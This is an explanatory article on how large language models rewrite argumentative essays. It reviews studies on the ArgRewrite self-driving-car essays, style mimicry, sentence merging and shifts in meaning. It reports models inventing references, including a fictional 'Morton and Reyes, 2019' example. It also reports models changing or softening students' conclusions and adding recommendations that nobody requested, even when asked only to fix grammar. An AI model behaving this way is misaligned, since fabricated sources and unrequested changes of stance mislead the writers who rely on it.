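# How large language models rewrite argumentative essays: style copying, invented citations and changes of structure

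## What a language model does when asked to improve an essay

People often ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, to improve a draft they have written. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of about 1.1 million messages and found that writing made up 24% of all use in mid-2025, down from 36% a year earlier, and about 40% of work-related use. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users supplied text for editing, critique, translation or summary. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), writing was still among the top three uses in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong) found that 94% of 1,054 UK undergraduates use generative AI to support assessed work, including for explanations and summaries. The Decoder reports that 25% generate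 text and edit it before submitting it.

Suppose a student has written this paragraph for an essay on self-driving cars:

> Self-driving cars would make our roads safer. Most crashes happens because a driver was tired or distracted (Hale, 2017), and a computer is never either one. People say they could not trust a machine, but trust is a coat you only buy after it rains.

(The example is fictional, but assume that Hale's article exists.) A minimal edit, meaning a change limited to what the request names, would here correct the grammar: "happens" becomes "happen" and every other word stays. If the student types "improve this" instead, the chatbot may return a full rewrite:

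> Although public trust in autonomous vehicles remains limited, the technology could substantially improve road safety. Driver fatigue and distraction cause most collisions (Hale, 2017), and computers are subject to neither.

Or it may return this:

> Self-driving cars would make our roads safer. Most crashes happen because a driver was tired or distracted (Hale, 2017), and a computer is never either one. People say they could not trust a machine, but trust is a coat you only buy after it rains and an umbrella you only miss when it is gone. Passengers who have taken one ride are twice as willing to take another (Morton and Reyes, 2019).

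The model cited Morton and Reyes, who do not exist, and added a second ride that the student never mentioned. This example does not show whether models often invent references, or why.

The two versions also differ in style. The longer version keeps the coat and adds an umbrella in the same manner. The shorter version drops the coat, along with the student's short words and habit of addressing the reader as "you". Such habits of word choice, sentence shape and tone make up an author's implicit style, which researchers measure statistically. They are harder to notice than visible conventions such as a repeated phrase, a citation format, headings and bullet points. A model could copy the visible conventions and still weaken the implicit style, so evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other.

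The shorter version also changes the structure of the argument by moving the worry about trust from the end to the beginning and removing the student's answer to it. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reported that one model copied the oddities of the human draft it was given to improve and added references that did not exist. Later studies partly support and partly contradict these findings.

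### How the new version comes about

A language model, as Chatterji and colleagues describe it, is a function. Its input is a string of text and its output is a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a chunk of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text so far and runs the function again. Write *r* for the request, *s* for the source text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the new version. The probability of a particular rewrite is then

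$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid r, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid r, s, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". In words, the model conditions each new token on the request, the draft and whatever it has already generated of the new version.

A language model that rewrites an essay has to generate every sentence again, including those it doesn't change, whereas a person editing in a word processor can leave those sentences in the file. A sentence stays the same only if the software picks the original token at every step. It usually does, because having the draft in the input makes the original wording very likely, but small chances of a different token add up over a whole essay. For illustration, if each token in a 516-word draft (about 690 tokens) had a 99.9% chance of coming back unchanged, the entire draft would come back word for word only about half the time (0.999^690 ≈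 0.50). Real probabilities differ from token to token, and a request to improve the text lowers them wherever another wording looks like an improvement. Some editing tools avoid the problem by having the model list its changes, which ordinary software then applies to the stored draft.

The model also regenerates the student's own reference token by token, so "Hale, 2017" could become "Hale, 2018".

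The likelihood of each token depends on the model's training, which for chatbots usually has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given the student's paragraph followed by "improve this", a base model may well produce the student's next paragraph or a teacher's comment, since either could plausibly follow in a document. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which treats "improve this" as a task to carry out.

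Post-training also shapes what the model produces when a request doesn't define "improve". The training examples and grades reflect someone's general idea of a good response, and a grader has no particular attachment to the coat. The student may have one, but that preference can affect the output only if the student states it or the draft makes it evident.

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a legal database, before the model generates anything, and adds what it finds to the input alongside the request and the draft. In the formula, the retrieved passages join *r* and *s* to the right of the bar. If Hale's article is among them, the model can copy its title and year. Without retrieval, any work that neither the draft nor the request mentions has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, which do not store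 references as separate records the way a library catalogue does. ChatGPT launched without web search and added it later, so the same chatbot may answer with or without retrieval. Even after a search, the model generates its reply one token at a time, so a retrieved passage makes a correct reference more likely but does not guarantee it.

### The parts of an argument

Describing how a rewrite changes an essay's structure requires names for the essay's parts. Stab and Gurevych (2016) use three in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*. The major claim is the author's standpoint on the whole topic, and it usually appears in both the introduction and the conclusion. A claim is the central statement of a single argument for or against the major claim. A premise is a reason for or against a claim or another premise. Because each premise has exactly one target, the essay forms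 a tree with the major claim at its root.

The major claim in the student's introduction might be that self-driving cars benefit society. The claim "Self-driving cars would make our roads safer" supports it and has two premises of its own, one about tired or distracted drivers and one about computers. The claim that people could not trust a machine opposes the major claim, and the line about the coat is a premise that attacks this objection. The shorter rewrite keeps both claims and drops only one premise, the line about the coat. But that line was the student's only reply to the objection, which now opens the paragraph unanswered.

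Counts of claims and premises are inexact because annotators sometimes disagree about which is which. Stab and Gurevych had three annotators independently label the same 80 essays and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.88 for major claims, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims. Where one annotator marked a claim, another marked a premise about 31% of the time. Connecting words help readers tell the two apart, since "therefore" often introduces a claim and "because" a premise. A rewrite that swaps or removes these words could change a sentence's label without changing the reasoning, so a small shift in the number of claims between a draft and its rewrite is weak evidence that the argument has changed.

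### Three kinds of faulty citation

An invented citation refers to a work that does not exist, as "Morton and Reyes, 2019" does. Many writers call this a hallucinated citation.

A corrupted reference cites a real work with incorrect details. For example, an essay would contain a corrupted reference if it cited Stab and Gurevych's article with the date 2009 and a third author. If enough details are wrong, nobody can tell which real work was meant, and whether the reference is corrupted or invented becomes a matter of judgement.

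An unsupported citation gives the correct details of a real work but attaches them to a claim the work does not make. For example, an essay might cite the same article to support the claim that self-driving cars prevent crashes, when the article is about how to label arguments in student essays.

Searching a good catalogue will reveal most invented citations, and comparing a citation with its catalogue entry will reveal whether it has been corrupted. Somebody has to read the cited work to find an unsupported citation, so a study that checks only whether each work exists will miss the problem in the self-driving-car example.

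### The ArgRewrite essays

Several of the rewriting experiments use essays from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), which recruited 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh. Most were students, and the other 14% were mostly postdoctoral researchers and lecturers. Each read the same short article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, then wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper on whether the cars benefit society. They had to explain the advantages and disadvantages, then choose a side and argue for it with evidence from the article and a counter-argument. Many of the essays open with a balanced account because the assignment required one, but a model that receives only the draft doesn't have those instructions.

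A few days later, each writer received an email from an expert listing two to four strengths and two to four weaknesses of the draft, based on a scoring guide with ten criteria. In one sample message, the expert wrote that every claim has relevant evidence, "though that evidence may be brief or general", that the ideas come in an inconsistent order and that the essay has no rebuttal. The writer then produced a second draft at home. For the third draft, the writers came to a computer lab, where most of them saw their earlier changes on screen, each labeled with its purpose, before revising again. The essays grew from an average of 516 words to 568 and then 665.

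Kashefi and colleagues also had trained annotators record the purpose of each change. Of 3,238 sentence-level changes, 1,030 concerned word choice and 200 concerned evidence. Only 77 concerned organisation, although it was one of the feedback criteria. These writers mostly kept their arguments in the same order, which gives a baseline for judging how much a model rearranges an essay.

The essays are also useful because people wrote them before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the human revisions show what people did without a chatbot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models the first drafts and the expert feedback, then compared the results with the writers' own second drafts. The comparison is close but not perfectly even, because a writer who learned that a claim needed better evidence could go back to the article, while a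 model with only the draft and the feedback in its input has to find that evidence in the draft or generate it from its weights.

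## The 2025 experiment that reported copied style and invented references

Huber and Niklaus, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, wanted to know what language models change when someone asks them to improve an argument. They assembled 57 automatic measurements, named CLEAR, and applied them to thousands of rewrites. They published the study in November 2025 in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. The study is mostly about statistics, but a few sentences, based on reading a few dozen of the rewrites, report that a model copied the writers' oddities and added references of its own.

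### Models, texts and requests

Huber and Niklaus chose six models that anyone can download, with between 560 million and 70 billion weights. The models were two sizes of Bloomz, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, OLMo 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, which the chip company Nvidia made from a Meta model. Both Bloomz models produced very short, barely legible texts, so the analysis covers the other four.

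The models rewrote the ArgRewrite essays on self-driving cars, 402 persuasive student essays that Stab and Gurevych annotated, and the 89 Microtexts, which are arguments of about four sentences each in English and German. Each of the three ArgRewrite drafts counts as a separate dataset, making five in total. A model that received a third draft was improving an essay that its writer had already revised twice. The model did not see the expert's feedback.

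Huber and Niklaus tried five prompting methods. The simplest, 3-shot prompting, gave the model the topic, three demonstrations and the essay, with the instruction "Your task is to improve it". Each demonstration showed the first five sentences that a human writer had changed between two drafts. Branch-Solve-Merge had the model list aspects to improve, sort them into two groups, write a version of the essay for each group and merge the two versions. Self-Discover had it choose from a list of general problem-solving questions and draw up a plan before writing. The Genetic Algorithm method started with four phrasings of the instruction (one was "Make the next argument not suck"), had a model compare the results and combined the phrasings that did best. In Little Brother, which they devised themselves, Huber and Niklaus gave Llama a smaller model's answer, described it as the work of Llama's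 little brother and told Llama to correct any mistakes. None of these prompts mentions references.

They also deliberately left "improve" undefined. Formally, a new argument *A′* improves on *A* if *Q*(*A′*) > *Q*(*A*), where *Q* measures quality. They gave no formula for *Q* because quality depends on who is arguing and for whom. The experiment therefore shows how each model responded to an open-ended request.

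Most of the published detail is about Llama with 3-shot prompting. Huber and Niklaus sometimes attribute these numbers to "the models" in general, but their appendix shows that they come from Llama with that prompt. The figures below do too, unless another model is named.

### Matching sentences before and after

Huber and Niklaus traced what happened to each sentence with BERTAlign, a program designed to pair the sentences of a text with those of its translation. It represents each sentence by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences of similar meaning get similar lists, and pairs the closest matches. The number of sentences on each side of a match determines the operation. One draft sentence matched with one rewritten sentence is a copy, even if the model rephrased it. One matched with several is a split, several with one is a merge, and several with several is a fusion.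 An unmatched draft sentence is a deletion, and an unmatched rewritten sentence is an addition.

Take the student's three-sentence paragraph about safer roads, and suppose that a model returns this:

> Self-driving cars would make our roads safer, because most crashes happen when a driver is tired or distracted (Hale, 2017) and a computer is never either one. People say they could not trust a machine, but trust is a coat you only buy after it rains. Passengers who have taken one ride are twice as willing to take another (Morton and Reyes, 2019).

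The opening sentence matches two sentences of the draft, so it is a merge. The sentence about the coat is a copy, and the one about passengers is an addition.

If the model had left out the passengers and put "(Morton and Reyes, 2019)" after the line about the coat, the program would have counted a copy and no additions, because that sentence still matches its original. A low number of added sentences is therefore no evidence that a rewrite is free of invented references. The scheme also has no category for moved text. If a model moves the worry about trust from the end of a paragraph to the beginning, the program has to classify the change as something else, such as a deletion.

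The table gives the average results per text that Huber and Niklaus report, including two measures of structure discussed further down.

| | First drafts | Second drafts | Third drafts | Persuasive essays | Microtexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of draft (characters) | 3,128 | 3,464 | 4,075 | 1,920 | 472 |
| Length of rewrite (characters) | 2,348 | 2,512 | 2,551 | 1,830 | 662 |
| Change in length | −25% | −27% | −37% | −5% | +40% |
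| Merges | 5.51 | 6.76 | 7.78 | 3.11 | 0.47 |
| Copies | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.79 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Fusions | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Additions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Deletions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Change in number of premises | −4.88 | −6.55 | −8.90 | −2.54 | −0.11 |
| Change in depth of rhetorical tree | −21% | −22% | −33% | −19% | +17% |

Llama mostly condensed the existing text. It merged sentences between five and eight times per ArgRewrite essay and rarely added or deleted a whole one. In their first revision, the human writers added about six sentences per essay, deleted four and modified nine, according to Kashefi and colleagues. Unlike Llama, they also had feedback that often called for new material.

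Huber and Niklaus define splits but don't report how many there were, and many sentences seem to be unaccounted for. Their classification of argument parts gives every sentence one label, and the changes in those labels add up to a net loss of seven sentences per first draft, from about 25 to about 18. Copies, merges and additions account for only eight of the remaining 18, and one fusion per essay could hardly account for the other ten. Either Llama also split many sentences, or the two programs counted sentences differently, for instance in bullet points. The net loss supports the conclusion that Llama condensed the essays, but whether merging was its most common operation depends on the number of splits.

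### Shorter texts, longer words

The longer the ArgRewrite draft, the more Llama cut. The third drafts were about 950 characters longer than the first drafts, but their rewrites were only about 200 characters longer than those of the first drafts. The Microtexts, by contrast, grew by 40%. Huber and Niklaus suggest that the model was adding detail to arguments that were too short. The pattern would also fit a model that moves texts towards a typical length. The demonstrations may have contributed to the cuts, since each contained only five sentences and could have led the model to write short rewrites. Averaged over all four models with the same prompt, length fell by 16%, from 2,116 to 1,779 characters, so the cut of up to 37% shouldn't be read as typical of language models.

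Character counts understate how much Llama removed, because it used longer words. Average word length in the essays rose by about a quarter, and the number of words with four to six syllables rose by 36% to 96%. The averages for the first drafts suggest that Llama removed roughly 37% of the words and 25% of the characters.

The longer words also lowered the Flesch reading ease score, which is based on words per sentence and syllables per word, by 41% to 44% on every dataset. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the longer words conveyed more information "without negatively impacting readability", citing the word-level scores as evidence. Their reading ease figures contradict this, at least for Llama, though some of the smaller models raised the score.

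The paper's statements about sentence length also conflict. According to one heading, models decrease it, but the passage on argument parts mentions an increase. The appendix shows that both can be true, depending on whether length is measured in words or characters. On the essays, words per sentence fell by 5% to 17%, but the words got so much longer that characters per sentence rose by 5% to 17%. Sentences got longer by both measures only on the Microtexts.

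The figures on tone are less reliable. Huber and Niklaus scored each English text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) and state that the score fell for all the English texts. In their appendix, however, the score hardly changed when Llama rewrote the second drafts and rose by 41% when it rewrote the third drafts. They also report 335 negative shifts, 203 neutral ones and 211 positive ones, which add up to 749, the number of English texts. The negative share is therefore 44.7%, but they print 46.16%, and the other two percentages are also wrong. These errors are small. A bigger problem is that they expressed each shift as a percentage of the draft's score, which was almost zero for some essays. The mean shift was +629% and the median was −15%. On the original scale, the average score fell from 0.13 to 0.11, which is too little to show that Llama made arguments noticeably more negative.

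### Fewer premises and shallower trees

A classifier labelled each sentence as a major claim, a claim, a premise or none of these. The number of claims in the ArgRewrite essays barely changed, but the number of premises fell by between five and nine per essay. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that Llama kept the students' points but removed many of the reasons for them.

That reading is doubtful because the classifier gives each sentence only one label. In the merged sentence about safer roads, the claim and its premises all survive, but if the classifier labels the sentence a claim, the count drops by one premise although the student's reasoning is intact. Huber and Niklaus suspect that this happened often, and given the number of merges they are probably right. The classifier also mislabels about 23% of English sentences. The drop in premises therefore probably overstates how many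 reasons Llama removed, and nobody checked by hand how many were gone. Sentences with no role in the argument also fell by two to three per ArgRewrite essay, which fits Huber and Niklaus's view that the rewrites were more focused.

A different program measures rhetorical structure, using Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a text as a tree. The program links neighbouring clauses through relations such as cause, contrast or condition, then links the resulting groups until one tree covers the whole text. A deeper tree has more levels of nesting, such as reasons that support other reasons. The trees for Llama's rewrites were 19% to 33% shallower than those for the original essays. Shorter texts have fewer clauses to link, but that explains only part of the difference, because the persuasive essays lost 19% of their depth and only 5% of their characters.

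In the essays, relations that state a condition ("if the sensors fail, the driver must take over") fell by 78% to 87% and explanations by 55% to 70%, while contrasts fell by at most 26%. These drops may partly reflect lost connecting words rather than lost relations, because the program that identifies relations finds a condition more easily when the sentence contains "if". The program is also unreliable, with an accuracy of about 58% in naming relations.

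The grammar changed in the same direction. In the essays, clauses joined by words like "and" or "but" fell by 67% to 81%, and relative clauses, which begin with words like "who" or "which", fell by 38% to 72%. Appositions, which rename a noun right after it, as in "fatigue, a leading cause of crashes, does not affect computers", more than doubled in the ArgRewrite essays. Llama seems to have used noun phrases where the students had used clauses, which would explain how sentences could merge and still contain fewer words.

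### Whether the rewrites were better

Huber and Niklaus prompted models to act as a strict writing lecturer and grade the drafts and the rewrites from 1 to 5 for coherence and for persuasion. Both scores rose for every model on every dataset, except that OLMo's persuasion score fell by about 2% on the first drafts and the Microtexts. Llama's largest gains were on the second drafts, where persuasion rose by 91% and coherence by 33%. Huber and Niklaus had expected the first drafts to gain most, because they had the most room for improvement, and they offer no explanation for the result.

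The persuasion prompt included an instruction to consider credibility, so a made-up reference could raise the score unless the grading model recognised it as made up. Such grades can also differ from human judgement. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6-astra produce two versions of paragraphs from computer science papers, one only polished and one revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two models acting as reviewers scored the revised versions 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, but four PhD students, reading a smaller set, found them harder to read, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The texts and requests differ from those in CLEAR, but the result is a good reason not to treat a model's grade as a reader's opinion.

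Huber and Niklaus did collect human opinions. Two raters compared 20 pairs of texts from each dataset in random order, without being told which was the rewrite, and on average they preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed on 65.83% of the texts. (That is 79 out of 120, so the German Microtexts probably counted as a separate set.)

That level of agreement is very low. If each rater had picked the rewrite for 79% of the texts, but independently of the other, they would have agreed on

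$$0.79^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.67$$

or 67% of them. The chance figure would be somewhat lower if one rater liked the rewrites much more than the other did. Either way, both could have had a general taste for Llama's prose while hardly agreeing at all on which essays it had made worse. Both raters were also authors of the study. They had already examined Llama's habits in other texts, and a rewrite with fresh headings or bullet points would have been easy to spot, so the comparison was blind only in a formal sense. The 79% shows that two computer scientists usually liked the result. It can't show whether the students or their teachers would have.

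### What the manual reading found

Huber and Niklaus manually compared ten randomly chosen drafts from each dataset with Llama's rewrites, 50 or 60 pairs in all. They noticed that Llama copied stylistic peculiarities in the drafts, but they don't describe any of these peculiarities or say how often this happened.

The copying was most likely limited to visible conventions, because Llama changed features of implicit style in the same set of rewrites. According to the automatic measurements, it raised the average word length by a quarter, replaced many clauses with noun phrases and cut the reading ease score by about 40%. A model that preserved implicit style would have left these figures roughly unchanged. A broader claim of copying is also hard to reconcile with the later results of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that newer models weakened the writers' voices in the same essays.

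Huber and Niklaus report the invented references under the same heading as the copied peculiarities. Some of the human writers had cited sources, and in those cases, they write, Llama "hallucinated further references". They give no example and don't explain how they established that the works did not exist. A reference that is new to an essay may still be real, or it may be a corrupted reference to a real work. They also don't report how many of the sampled drafts contained references or how many rewrites added invented ones, so readers can't tell how common the problem was.

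Even so, the observation is plausible. Writers earned credit under the ArgRewrite scoring guide for citing sources where appropriate, but Llama never received the article they drew on. If it added references to an essay that already cited sources, it had to generate them from its weights. Huber and Niklaus mention the lack of retrieval as a possible cause of the invented references.

Huber and Niklaus class the references as mimicry, which implies that Llama copied the convention of citing sources but invented the references themselves. This is compatible with results from a different task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to requests that didn't ask for them. It attributes all the fabrication it found to explicit requests to cite. Nobody asked Llama for citations, but it apparently added some to drafts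 that already had them, so references in a draft may have the same effect as a request for more. Testing this would require comparing drafts with and without references, and Huber and Niklaus don't report such a comparison.

The paper gives more detail about layout. Many of the persuasive essays devoted one paragraph to each claim. Llama kept that division and often added a heading to each paragraph that named its claim. In some essays whose paragraphs were not connected to one another, it used bullet points. Both changes made the existing structure visible without reordering the argument, which is consistent with the small numbers of added and deleted sentences. The original essays did not have these headings and bullet points, so Llama did more than mimic their layout.

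Llama was much less thorough with the reasoning. One ArgRewrite essay argues that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car and make it drive down a flight of stairs. The student doesn't explain this well in any of the three drafts, and Huber and Niklaus doubt that it is a realistic danger with current technology. Llama neither asked for an explanation nor cut the point, as an editor could have. This is a single essay, and the study didn't measure logical soundness systematically, but it shows that a rewrite can improve the prose, and possibly the grade for persuasion, without fixing a bad argument.

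### No replication on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The four models that Huber and Niklaus analysed date from 2024, and even the largest is far weaker than the chatbots people use in late 2026. CLEAR therefore doesn't show whether a current model would still add references to a student's essay.

The closest later studies measured other things. Abdulhai and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku to study changes in meaning, vocabulary and tone, but did not count added references or match sentences one by one. Liao and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 77 paragraphs from research papers, and tracked whether each original claim survived. Their template for comparing different requests forbids new results, numbers and citations, so that comparison cannot show whether models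 add references when nothing forbids it.

Their results do expose a gap in CLEAR's design, which is that it didn't test requests for light editing. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra retracted 7.9% of the original claims and added many qualifications that the paragraph didn't justify. When it was asked only to polish the paragraph, the level of unjustified qualifications stayed the same as in the originals. Huber and Niklaus used quite varied prompting methods, but all of them asked for a better argument and none asked for polishing or corrected grammar. This may partly explain Llama's merged sentences, new headings and extra references. A simple, direct test would be to give current models the same drafts, with and without references, under both kinds of request, and look up every reference that appears only in the rewrite.

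## The same student essays revised by people and by newer models

CLEAR compared each essay with a model's rewrite, so it couldn't show whether the writer would have made similar changes. To find out, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the 86 first drafts to three commercial models and compared the results with the writers' own second drafts. They conclude that models alter an essay's meaning even when asked only for light editing. Their results support this when the request is to revise or rewrite the essay, but much less when it is to correct the grammar.

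### Five requests

The models were gpt-5-mini from OpenAI, gemini-2.5-flash from Google and claude-haiku from Anthropic. All three are small, cheap models in their families, and newer models have since surpassed them. The charts label the Anthropic model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the sample essays label it Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model. Each model received the drafts with five different requests, once with the expert's feedback on the draft and once without it. Every request began by introducing the text as an essay draft.

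| Name of the request | Wording |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the "minimal" request as one for necessary corrections only. But it asked models for a rewrite of about the same length, which they could produce while replacing every sentence. The results for minimal edits are therefore results for same-length rewrites. The grammar request is the only one of the five that is for a minimal edit.

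### How much of the vocabulary changed

One of their measures ignores meaning and word order and looks only at which words a text contains. Counting how often each word occurs, and dividing by the total, gives a distribution over words. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, *P* for the draft and *Q* for the revision, by measuring how far each lies from their average *M*:

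$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\frac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common.

If the draft is "Computers outperform tired drivers" and the revision is "Computers outperform fatigued drivers", each word makes up a quarter of its sentence. The three shared words add nothing, because their *P*, *Q* and *M* are all 1/4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. "Tired" has *P* = 1/4 and *M* = 1/8, so it adds 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1/4 to the first sum, and "fatigued" adds the same to the second. Adding half of each sum gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which in this simple case is also the share of words replaced.

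The revision "Tired drivers outperform computers" would have a divergence of 0, even though it makes the opposite claim. A high divergence shows that a model replaced many of the writer's words, but it doesn't show whether the model kept the argument.

The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general request and the expert's feedback, claude-haiku distorted the essays least, averaging 0.476. The score for gpt-5-mini was nearly three times the human level, and many of its revisions exceeded 0.7.

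The charts call these numbers both "divergence" and "distance". A distance is usually the square root of a divergence, so the distance for the sentences about tired drivers would be 0.5. If the published numbers are square roots, claude-haiku's 0.476 means a divergence of about 0.23, and the human range becomes 0.04 to 0.09. The gap between people and models would then be proportionally wider.

With feedback, the same-length rewrites averaged 0.570 for claude-haiku, 0.576 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.616 for gpt-5-mini. So claude-haiku replaced more of the vocabulary when the request was meant to be minimal than when it was general. This would make sense if the model followed the word "rewrite" literally.

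### Longer shifts in a common direction

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for changes in meaning by computing an embedding for each draft and revision. They plotted the essays in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. An arrow from each first draft to its revision shows how far and in which direction the essay moved.

The arrows for the human revisions are short and point in many directions. The arrows for the models are longer and roughly parallel. Among them, gpt-5-mini's are the longest and claude-haiku's are the shortest. The pattern held for two embedding programs.

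Parallel arrows show that a model changed different essays in a similar way, but not what it changed. Embeddings mainly reflect meaning, but they can also reflect formality and length. A two-dimensional plot emphasises the largest difference. If the models had only made every essay more formal, the arrows might also have been parallel.

The models made the essays more formal. Under the general request, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the writers' own revisions typically changed each word class by less than 5%. The same-length rewrites had 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

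The models also used more emotional language, according to a lexicon that links words to emotions. In the general revisions, the share of positive words rose by 37% to 54% and the share of negative words by 24% to 38%. Both shares rise when words that carry little emotion are cut. The models cut pronouns and determiners such as "the" and "this", which probably explains some of the increase, so the essays didn't necessarily become more passionate.

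### What happened to the arguments

The essays themselves are the clearest evidence about meaning, and Abdulhai and colleagues print several in full. In one, a student argues that self-driving cars are too dangerous and too expensive. The draft has a few errors, such as a sentence that begins with a lower-case letter, and gpt-5-mini was asked to revise it for grammar.

The grammar edit turns the student's objection to self-driving cars in general into an objection to introducing them too soon. The student concludes that the cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", but the model calls this "likely" and limits it to "the near term". The student wants people to spend their time and energy on improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. The model keeps this recommendation but adds "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies", although the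 student never asks for more testing. The student also writes that tests under way in several places are already "proving" that the cars create more danger than their convenience is worth, which the model weakens to "suggest".

Some of the changes made the English worse. The draft opens by saying that not having to pay attention "is cool", but that dying because of a computer's mistake "is not". The model changed "is cool" to "sounds appealing" but kept "is not", so the two halves no longer match. It also called the listed places testing the cars "several states", although the first is Washington, D.C.

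The student's own second draft corrects the lower-case letter, adds a passage about what hackers could do, and drops one about the danger to disabled passengers. It leaves the opening and the final paragraph unchanged.

Another student doubts that America is ready for self-driving cars. The student argues that the cars cost over $100,000, so most people couldn't buy them, and that if everybody did, the loss of jobs would damage the economy. The student concludes that society should wait until the technology is better. When asked to expand on this, gpt-5-mini kept the view that widespread adoption is premature, but it replaced waiting with "aggressive, targeted pilots combined with rigorous oversight", a change of recommendation that the request didn't call for.

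One draft opposes self-driving cars, one supports them and a third is wary of them. None proposes introducing them gradually, but gpt-5-mini's general revisions of all three do, using terms such as "phased adoption" and "incremental deployment". The parallel arrows may represent changes like this, as the models seem to move essays from both sides towards careful, regulated progress.

The wary essay also shows why the human second draft isn't a perfect standard. In the first draft, the student would not buy a self-driving car, partly because driving is calming and enjoyable. In the second, the student went further and argued that society should not popularise the cars at all, which no model could have predicted from the first draft. The model's general revision instead has the student "support the continued development and careful integration" of the technology, and gives technical, legal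 and educational gaps as the reasons not to buy one. The model didn't need to invent that support or remove the student's own point about the pleasure of driving.

These examples come from a small selection, and gpt-5-mini changed the essays more than the other models did. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but this part of their analysis is qualitative, and they give no rate.

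### How much of the change came from the feedback

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the expert's feedback calls for changes to content. In the sample message that Kashefi and colleagues print, the expert criticises an unclear stance and a missing rebuttal. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021), an earlier paper on the same essays, prints a message telling the writer that the essay answers only part of the assignment. A model given such a message and asked to revise for grammar has conflicting instructions, and it can hardly act on the feedback without changing the argument.

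The printed grammar edits were probably made under these conditions. In the essay that supports self-driving cars, the student's second draft and the model's grammar edit both add a passage on why some people oppose them, which suggests both were responding to the same comment. Feedback might also explain why the model added a sentence near the beginning of the sceptical essay stating its position. It is harder to see how feedback would explain the softer conclusion.

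The runs without feedback test this directly. The table shows the average embedding shift for the two models that have figures for both conditions. The embeddings for the two requests come from different programs, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Request | Model | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Grammar | gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |
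| Same-length rewrite | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| Same-length rewrite | gpt-5-mini | 0.294 | 0.240 |

The objection is largely right for grammar edits. Without the feedback, the shift was about two-thirds smaller. Measured with the embedding program used for the rewrites, grammar edits without feedback moved the essays by about 0.05 or less, a fraction of the shift the rewrites caused. The claim that models change an essay's meaning when asked only to correct its grammar therefore depends heavily on runs in which the models had also received advice about its content.

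The objection fails for rewrites. Without feedback, the shift grew for one model and shrank moderately for the other, and the models replaced about as much of the vocabulary as they did with feedback. Under the general request, the changes in emotional language were even larger without feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the expert's comments restrained the models, perhaps because the comments on each essay gave the model something specific to work on.

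A student who asks only for grammar corrections, without pasting in a teacher's comments, should therefore expect far less change than one who asks for a revision. The experiment didn't measure how often even these lighter edits alter a conclusion.

### A trial with 100 writers

The second part of the study looked at how people choose to use a chatbot. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them use a chatbot, while the other 45 wrote without one.

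Many of those with access to the chatbot hardly used it, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their essay. The researchers therefore divided the 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users before analysing the results. The light users reported that the chatbot had generated less than 40% of their text, and their transcripts confirmed this.

A language model then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 34%, for example, or from 50% to 84%.

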